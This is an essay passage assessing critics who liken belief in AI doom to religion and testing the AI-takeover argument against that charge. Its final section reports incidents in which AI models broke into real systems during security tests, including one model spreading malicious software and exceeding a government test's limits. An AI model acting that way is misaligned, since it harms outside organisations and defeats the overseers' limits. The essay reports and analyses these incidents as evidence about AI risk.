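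This is good evidence of a resemblance. But Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, goes further and calls the belief in uploading a result of "pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". A shared structure cannot establish that cause, because people who hate ageing and death might come up with the idea of a better body on their own. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld also pointed out in 2002 that advocates of a posthuman future were at odds with most of what Christianity promises. Geraci wanted the public and scientists to debate the religious content of Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, but he did not conclude that the two men were wrong.

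O'Gieblyn gives more of the history in a 2017 essay for the magazine n+1, which the Oxford Martin School has republished in abridged form. She argues that transhumanist theories are "a secular outgrowth of Christian eschatology". She had lost her faith at Bible school before reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2006. Her teachers had told her that she was living in the next-to-last dispensation, and Kurzweil similarly wrote that evolution was in its fifth epoch and the Singularity was coming.

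As evidence, Burton cites a line of Christians who thought people could bring about the resurrection themselves. Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar, tried to make an elixir that would give the body the qualities Paul described. Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox ascetic of the nineteenth century, wrote that resurrection would be a task "not of miracle but of knowledge and common labour". The French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin proposed in 1949 that a global network of machines would merge human minds and lead to an "Omega Point", at which humanity would join with God. His friend Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist, removed God from the scheme and called the result transhumanism.

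The link from Teilhard to Huxley is the best supported in this history, because the two men knew each other and exchanged ideas. Other links are more speculative. O'Gieblyn notes that the word "transhuman" first appeared in English in an 1814 translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, but she only supposes that Teilhard took it from there. One of her best examples counts against the idea that transhumanists inherited their thinking from Christianity. Kurzweil compares the self to the pattern that water makes in a river, which persists while the molecules change, and O'Gieblyn found the same comparison in Origen, a third-century Christian theologian. She assumes that transhumanists don't read the church fathers. If she is right, people who ask how a person could survive a change of body may reach the same answer independently.

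Kurzweil read O'Gieblyn's essay, liked it, and emailed her. He wrote that religious people use pre-modern metaphors for the transcendent future, while he uses technological ones. She took him to mean that they were all describing the same thing.

By 2024 Burton had extended the comparison to AI risk. She told The Nation that techno-optimists reminded her of Christians who expect to build a better world before Christ returns, and that talk of existential risk reminded her of the pessimists she grew up among. In her view, the two sides reinforce each other and crowd out discussion of the harm that technology does now.

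### Power, hell and the fear of death

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres focus more on the ideas' effects in the world. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their paper, which Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the drive to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and "centralize power", and that talk of "safety" helps their builders evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, for which engineers can develop safety procedures.

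The religious part of the argument comes mostly from Torres, who left evangelical Christianity, became a transhumanist, and later gave up transhumanism too. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres compares the Singularity to the Rapture, an AI apocalypse to the last judgement, and cryonics to the hope of resurrection. Torres calls the quarrel between AI "doomers" and "accelerationists", who want to build AI as fast as possible, a "clash of eschatologies" within one faith.

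Torres cites the histories of the AI companies as part of the evidence for the movements' influence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI", and backers linked to effective altruism helped to fund Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. This shows that the ideas mattered to people who now have a great deal of money and power, but not that the seven movements form one ideology. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the thesis is "highly polemical" and leaves out other strands of AI's history. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, who criticised the label in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects to being grouped with the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many of Brennan's friends think that it could kill everyone.

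Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, uses the word "religion" most literally. His book *Tech Agnostic* (2024) treats technology as a faith with its own doctrines and hell. *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an article adapted from the book, begins with an actual church, Way of the Future. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered it with the American tax authorities for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed it in 2021, gave its remaining $172,000 or so to a civil rights fund, and announced a revival in 2023, saying that a "couple thousand people" were joining him.

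The hell is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong. In it, a benevolent superintelligence would do more good the sooner it existed, so it might decide to torture everyone who had heard of it and failed to help build it. Epstein calls this a more influential attempt than Levandowski's to organise a community around fear of an artificial god. That seems wrong, since Yudkowsky deleted the idea from the site and banned discussion of it, whereas churches that believe in hell usually preach about it. Epstein is more persuasive when he cites Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who told him that the resurrection of the dead and the Singularity are "the same thing" in his mind, although Cannon already had a religion.

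Epstein thinks fear of death lies behind all this. He would rather people cared for one another, built institutions and accepted that they will die.

### Burton beside the other critics

These critics mostly take the Christian end times as their model, while Burton relies more on Hermetic magic and the history of self-making. The difference is of emphasis, since *Strange Rites* also describes Silicon Valley's techno-utopians as "fundamentally eschatological". O'Gieblyn's history overlaps with Burton's too, since it includes Bacon's elixir, which belongs to alchemy, and Fedorov, who gave human beings a job that most Christians leave to God. But Fedorov and Teilhard believed they were carrying out God's plan, whereas the later figures in Burton's history want to take God's place.

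Each model explains something the other leaves out. The end-times model accounts for the sense that a sudden break is coming soon, and the magical model accounts for the engineers' ambition. The magical model could also explain fear of AI better than it does in Burton's argument, because a magician who loses control of what he has summoned is a closer match for AI doom than a believer waiting for the Rapture. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, likens AI's prophets to the alchemists who won the support of the emperor Rudolf II. One of his examples is John Dee, who also appears in Burton's talk at McGill. Farrell also cites the journalist Ezra Klein's description of AI's coders as people who think they are casting summoning spells without knowing what will come through.

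The critics also differ in what they criticise. Geraci and O'Gieblyn examine beliefs, mostly in books, while Gebru and Torres are concerned with power. Burton writes about a community and what it did for its members, and treats money and influence only as background. Epstein shares her interest in what people need from a religion, but he is an atheist, while her unease about humans becoming godlike is Christian.

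Burton does not say whether the forecasts about AI are true. Neither does Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich and is more neutral than most of these writers. She told Brickell, in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, that religion "should not be a dirty word" in discussions of AI. She thinks people who avoid the subject miss a chance to reflect on their own stories and lose what religious thinkers have worked out over millennia. She also says that the new AI gods some people claim to have discovered fit existing types of god.

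Becker is much more direct. He calls the shared outlook an "ideology of technological salvation", in which people need only align AI, and technology will solve everything else. Farrell says Becker takes the believers seriously but argues that they are terribly wrong because their dreams ignore physical limits. Farrell complicates this critique with Max Weber's argument that fear of damnation drove Calvinists to work and save, which helped create modern capitalism. Strange beliefs about salvation may similarly have helped produce real advances in AI.

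Torres, one of the harshest critics of the AI "religion", still accepts a version of its most frightening forecast. Torres calls the promised utopia a "mirage" but thinks that trying to build it will lead to human extinction.

Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) draws the strongest conclusion from the religious parallel. Thelot sets out six stages of an apocalyptic story: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. AI narratives have all six, so Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as signs of "repressed ancient anxieties". But the match depends on combining two groups' stories, since the prophecy and utopia come from AI's enthusiasts and the threat comes mainly from the doomers. The pattern is also very broad. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last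 moment, and an accurate warning about an asteroid would fit the pattern too.

| Writer | Main model | Main target | View of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geraci | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Belief | Leaves them open to debate |
| O'Gieblyn | Christian resurrection and end times | Belief | Suspects wishful thinking |
| Gebru and Torres | Eugenics; for Torres, also Christian end times | Power | Torres rejects the utopia but expects extinction if people pursue it |
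| Epstein | Organised religion | Belief and community | Explains them by fear of death |
| Becker | Technological salvation | Belief and its influence | Says the believers are wrong |
| Thelot | Jewish and Christian end times | Belief and inequality | Gives the warnings little weight in policy |
| Singler | Many religions, including paganism | How people talk about AI | Takes no side |
| Burton | Hermetic magic and self-making | Community and ambition | Does not judge them |

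Little evidence suggests that Burton influenced these critics. Geraci's article and O'Gieblyn's essay came out before Burton's first column on the rationalists in December 2018. Thelot cites Geraci but not Burton. Epstein's article and Farrell's review do not mention Burton either. Neither does the Religion News Service report on Torres, although Burton used to write a column for the agency.

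## Does calling AI doom a religion answer the case for it?

Thelot concluded that policymakers need not give the warnings about AI much weight because the story behind them resembles a religious one. That follows only if the resemblance is evidence about what a superintelligent machine would do. Most writers who draw the comparison say much more about the people who fear AI than about their argument, so this section starts with the argument.

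### The argument itself

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the argument but call the book the nearest thing to a canonical statement of it. In outline:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they will probably succeed if nobody stops them.
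2. Engineers train these systems and do not write their goals line by line, so they cannot choose what a system ends up wanting. Its preferences will probably be alien to ours.
3. Few such preferences would be best served by keeping people alive. The system would not have to hate anyone, only to have other uses for the things people need.
4. If people resisted, they would lose, as other animals have lost to humans.
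5. Engineers would have to get the goals right on the first attempt, because a superintelligence with the wrong ones would not let them try again.

The case for AI doom relies heavily on a comparison with other animals. *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (Johnson, 2026) puts this comparison near the start of its summary of the book. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, Yudkowsky and Soares want the whole world to hold off until someone can guarantee alignment, which means giving an AI system the goals that people intend. The online supplement from MIRI includes a draft treaty.

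A reviewer for Lawfare thinks the case depends on three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The third question bears on step five, because if weaker systems fail visibly first, engineers may get some of the practice that Yudkowsky and Soares say they will not have. Barnett and colleagues complain that the book offers little evidence for such a confident title. They have a stake in the matter, since critics tell them their own work will destroy the world.

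These objections are about machines. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the five steps, and pointing out that Revelation also describes the end of the world doesn't refute any of them.

### How rationalists answer the charge

Rationalists were discussing their resemblance to a cult more than a decade before Burton wrote about them. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, Yudkowsky (2007) discussed a news story alleging that Wikipedia's senior administrators had become obsessed with banning critics. He attributed such behaviour to people's tendency to favour their own group, not to encyclopaedias attracting fanatics. He argued that this tendency makes any group with an unusual goal drift towards cultishness, even if the goal is good or is called "rationality". The followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, for example, praised reason and still became a near-cult. Yudkowsky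 thought members should ask how much cultishness their group has, and where, and keep working against it.

Rationalists have not always managed this. Several people interviewed for Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* thought Yudkowsky's essays on rationality supplied the raw material for a cult, although he shows little interest in running one and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Dissent does circulate, though, even at organisations with roots in effective altruism. One of them, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has a page called *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* that links to several critiques of the book, including the one by Barnett and colleagues.

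If Yudkowsky is right that true and false causes drift toward cultishness alike, cultishness is no evidence against a cause. But he supports this with a general claim about human nature and does not count any cases.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind one of the community's main blogs, attacked the label in Slate Star Codex's *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015). He had seen people call environmentalism, Apple, liberalism and conservatism religions, so he applied the label to the least religious thing he could think of, not stepping in front of buses. He found a commandment, a ritual of looking both ways, crossing guards for priests, and a terrible punishment for sinners. Alexander doesn't say so, but his example also shows that a belief can fit the pattern of a religion and still be true, since buses do kill people.

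Alexander then took some of this back, granting that a movement such as environmentalism can supply a person's friends, art and view of the world in a way that gun control rarely does, and that its members may treat evidence against its core beliefs as an attack on themselves. He would still call it a community, because "religion" suggests blind faith before anyone has shown it exists. Burton, whose definition of religion includes community, could accept most of this, so their disagreement is largely about vocabulary. Alexander's remark about evidence helps the critics more, because it means rationalists might be badly placed to notice a mistake in their own argument.

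### Where a belief comes from

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief false because of where it came from or why people hold it. Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis, but astronomers later found good evidence that the universe had been hot and dense at the start.

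The origins of a belief in AI doom can still matter to people who cannot assess the argument for it. They have to rely on those who can, and may reasonably ask whether those experts would believe in doom even if the argument were weak. If so, the experts' confidence should count for little with outsiders, though this doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

The dispute over secularised religion is older than AI. Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (2024), cites the philosopher Karl Löwith, who argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress was Christian eschatology in disguise and therefore illegitimate. Moynihan calls this kind of attack "genealogical undermining". Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress developed because the apocalypse repeatedly failed to arrive, and people gradually came to see history as something they made themselves. But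 Christianity had taught Europeans to expect an answer to what history was for, and they went on to look for one in the idea of progress, which could not answer that question.

Moynihan, a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, suspects that something similar is happening with AI. He concedes much to the critics. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham worried about a God of unlimited power and distinguished the orderly way God had chosen to act from everything God could do. Moynihan likens this to the modern distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence.

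Moynihan denies, however, that extinction is simply apocalypse without God. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas after human extinction the universe carries on with nobody in it to care about right and wrong. In his words, "extinction heralds only the ending of sense". He is mainly suspicious of the hopeful half of the story, in which an aligned AI settles history's questions for good and people spread the answers through space. He thinks he may have overreached in a similar way at the end of his 2020 book on the idea of human extinction. For Moynihan, the religious echoes are a reason to frame the danger carefully, but they do not show that it is unreal.

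### The record of failed doomsdays

The critics have a better argument than the genetic fallacy. People have predicted the end of civilisation many times, and it is still here. Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class, and the failures in this one make any new prediction look doubtful.

Ben Landau-Taylor reviews earlier predictions of catastrophe in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He dates the first popular fear of this kind to the aftermath of the First World War. The British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted mines, nuclear winter and an uninhabitably hot planet. In each case, Landau-Taylor argues, experts showed that a catastrophe was possible in principle, and then they or their popularisers began claiming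 that it was coming soon. The public waited twenty or thirty years and lost interest. He thinks AI forecasters are making the same leap, with elaborate numerical models that obscure what is really a feeling. Unlike William Miller, Yudkowsky avoids giving dates, but this also makes him hard to prove wrong.

Landau-Taylor excludes Christian prophecies from his class because they promised a utopia and relied on Christ to bring it, so his argument does not depend on the word "religion". He also says readers should judge each forecast on its technical merits.

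Some of his false alarms are hard to classify. Baldwin was wrong about civilisation but right that another great war would come and that aircraft would bomb cities. Pollution became manageable partly because rich countries required factories to clean up in the 1970s, so the people who raised the alarm may have helped prevent what they feared. And nobody could look back on a correct forecast of human extinction, so the record of such forecasts would contain only failures, whether the danger was large or small.

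Alexander returned to the argument in 2024 on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, after someone cited old fears about coffee as a reason not to worry about AI. He replied that people had also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. To use past panics as a guide, a critic would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, which Alexander thinks nobody has done and perhaps nobody could. He noticed that his own side argues in a similar way, since AI safety advocates like to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

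Religious form might still be useful evidence in addition to the track record, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that out of 1,000 warnings of catastrophe, 100 are true and 900 are false, so a warning starts with a 10 percent chance of being true. Suppose also that 90 percent of the false warnings, or 810, look religious. To draw a conclusion from a warning's religious form, a critic would also need to know how many of the 100 true warnings look religious.

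| True warnings that look religious (invented) | False alarms that look religious (invented) | Chance that a religious-looking warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 10% |
| 60 of 100 | 810 of 900 | about 7% |
| 10 of 100 | 810 of 900 | about 1% |

The first row is Yudkowsky's position, in which good and bad causes look alike, so the resemblance changes nothing. The second row comes from dividing 60 by 870, the total number of religious-looking warnings. The third is close to what a critic needs to dismiss the forecast, but even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying would be worth some attention. The argument depends on how often true warnings look religious, which nobody has measured.

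Some features that AI forecasts share with religion are probably better clues to whether the forecasts are true than others. As with Thelot's asteroid, true and false warnings of a sudden catastrophe should be almost equally likely to describe a sudden break and call for urgent action, so these features reveal little. A promise of paradise is more informative, since a disaster can be real without one. Many AI forecasts include such a promise. In Landau-Taylor's summary, Yudkowsky expects a permanent utopia if alignment succeeds. The religious parallel should therefore lower confidence in the utopia more than in the danger, which is also roughly where Moynihan directs his suspicion.

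### Who would want to believe in doom?

Critics can also argue that religious features are a sign of motivated reasoning, or believing something because you want it to be true. The motive is easy to find for the hopeful forecasts. The physicist Richard Jones, reviewing Adam Becker's book in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* (Soft Machines), highlights Becker's view that fear of death lies behind them. Becker quotes Kurzweil as saying that anyone who lives to 2029 will have a chance to live another 500 years.

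Fear of death does not explain a belief that everyone is about to die. Burton's interviews suggest a different motive, the excitement of belonging to a small group that might save humanity. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the danger from AI seriously, suggests something closer to temperament, a basic mistrust of nature and of intelligence itself that he calls "deep atheism". Yudkowsky has written that losing faith in the judgement of his Orthodox Jewish parents "broke my core emotional trust in the sanity of the people around me". Someone with that history might expect a new kind of mind to be hostile before seeing any evidence.

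But Carlsmith's account of how the belief feels does not sound comforting. When he talks to people who are not worried about AI, he sometimes feels a background tension lift. At his first rationalist winter solstice, the speakers told the audience that things might not be all right and that nobody knew whether they would be. Burton heard a more hopeful message in New York, perhaps because the events differed or because she and Carlsmith listened for different things. Carlsmith thinks that how far to trust nature, institutions or other people is ultimately an empirical question, and that Yudkowsky sometimes treats disagreement about it as a failure to face reality.

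The motive also has to explain believers outside the subculture. Torres, who attacks the whole movement, still expects extinction if people try to build its utopia. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite praise from Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Bernanke is an economist, and praising a book doesn't mean accepting its conclusion, but neither he nor Torres seems likely to be motivated by the subculture's solstice gatherings.

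### Does Burton make the mistake?

Burton never argues in *Rational Magic* that AI risk is unreal, so the essay does not commit the genetic fallacy. Its dismissive tone could still easily leave a reader thinking that the danger is imaginary.

In The New Atlantis, Burton faults the postrationalists for caring more about what spirituality does for them than about whether its claims are true. Leah Libresco Sargeant told Burton that they approach religion rather as people approach recreational drugs, to see where it takes them. Burton does not apply this complaint to AI, but it also fits a critic who explains the fear of AI entirely by the purpose and company it gives rationalists, because that critic has stopped asking whether the fear is well founded. Few Christians would accept that the comfort people take in the resurrection settles whether it happened, and the same standard should hold for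 a forecast about AI.

### Evidence about the machines

By late 2026, researchers could check parts of the five-step argument against the behaviour of real systems. In September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the internet connection was real. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it judged that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. Its checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

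This supports the second step of the argument, since Anthropic did not want its models to behave this way and could not find a single root cause. The third and fourth steps have much less support. The models kept to their exercises, did not coordinate with other AI agents and did not try to hide what they had done. In a test that recreated parts of the incidents, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a British government test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

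Outside reviewers have been somewhat more reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), from the evaluation group METR, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing.

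Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that finding without changing their minds, because their argument is about systems far more capable than those of July 2026. How soon such systems might arrive depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. If they had, AI's limited ability may not be reassuring for long.
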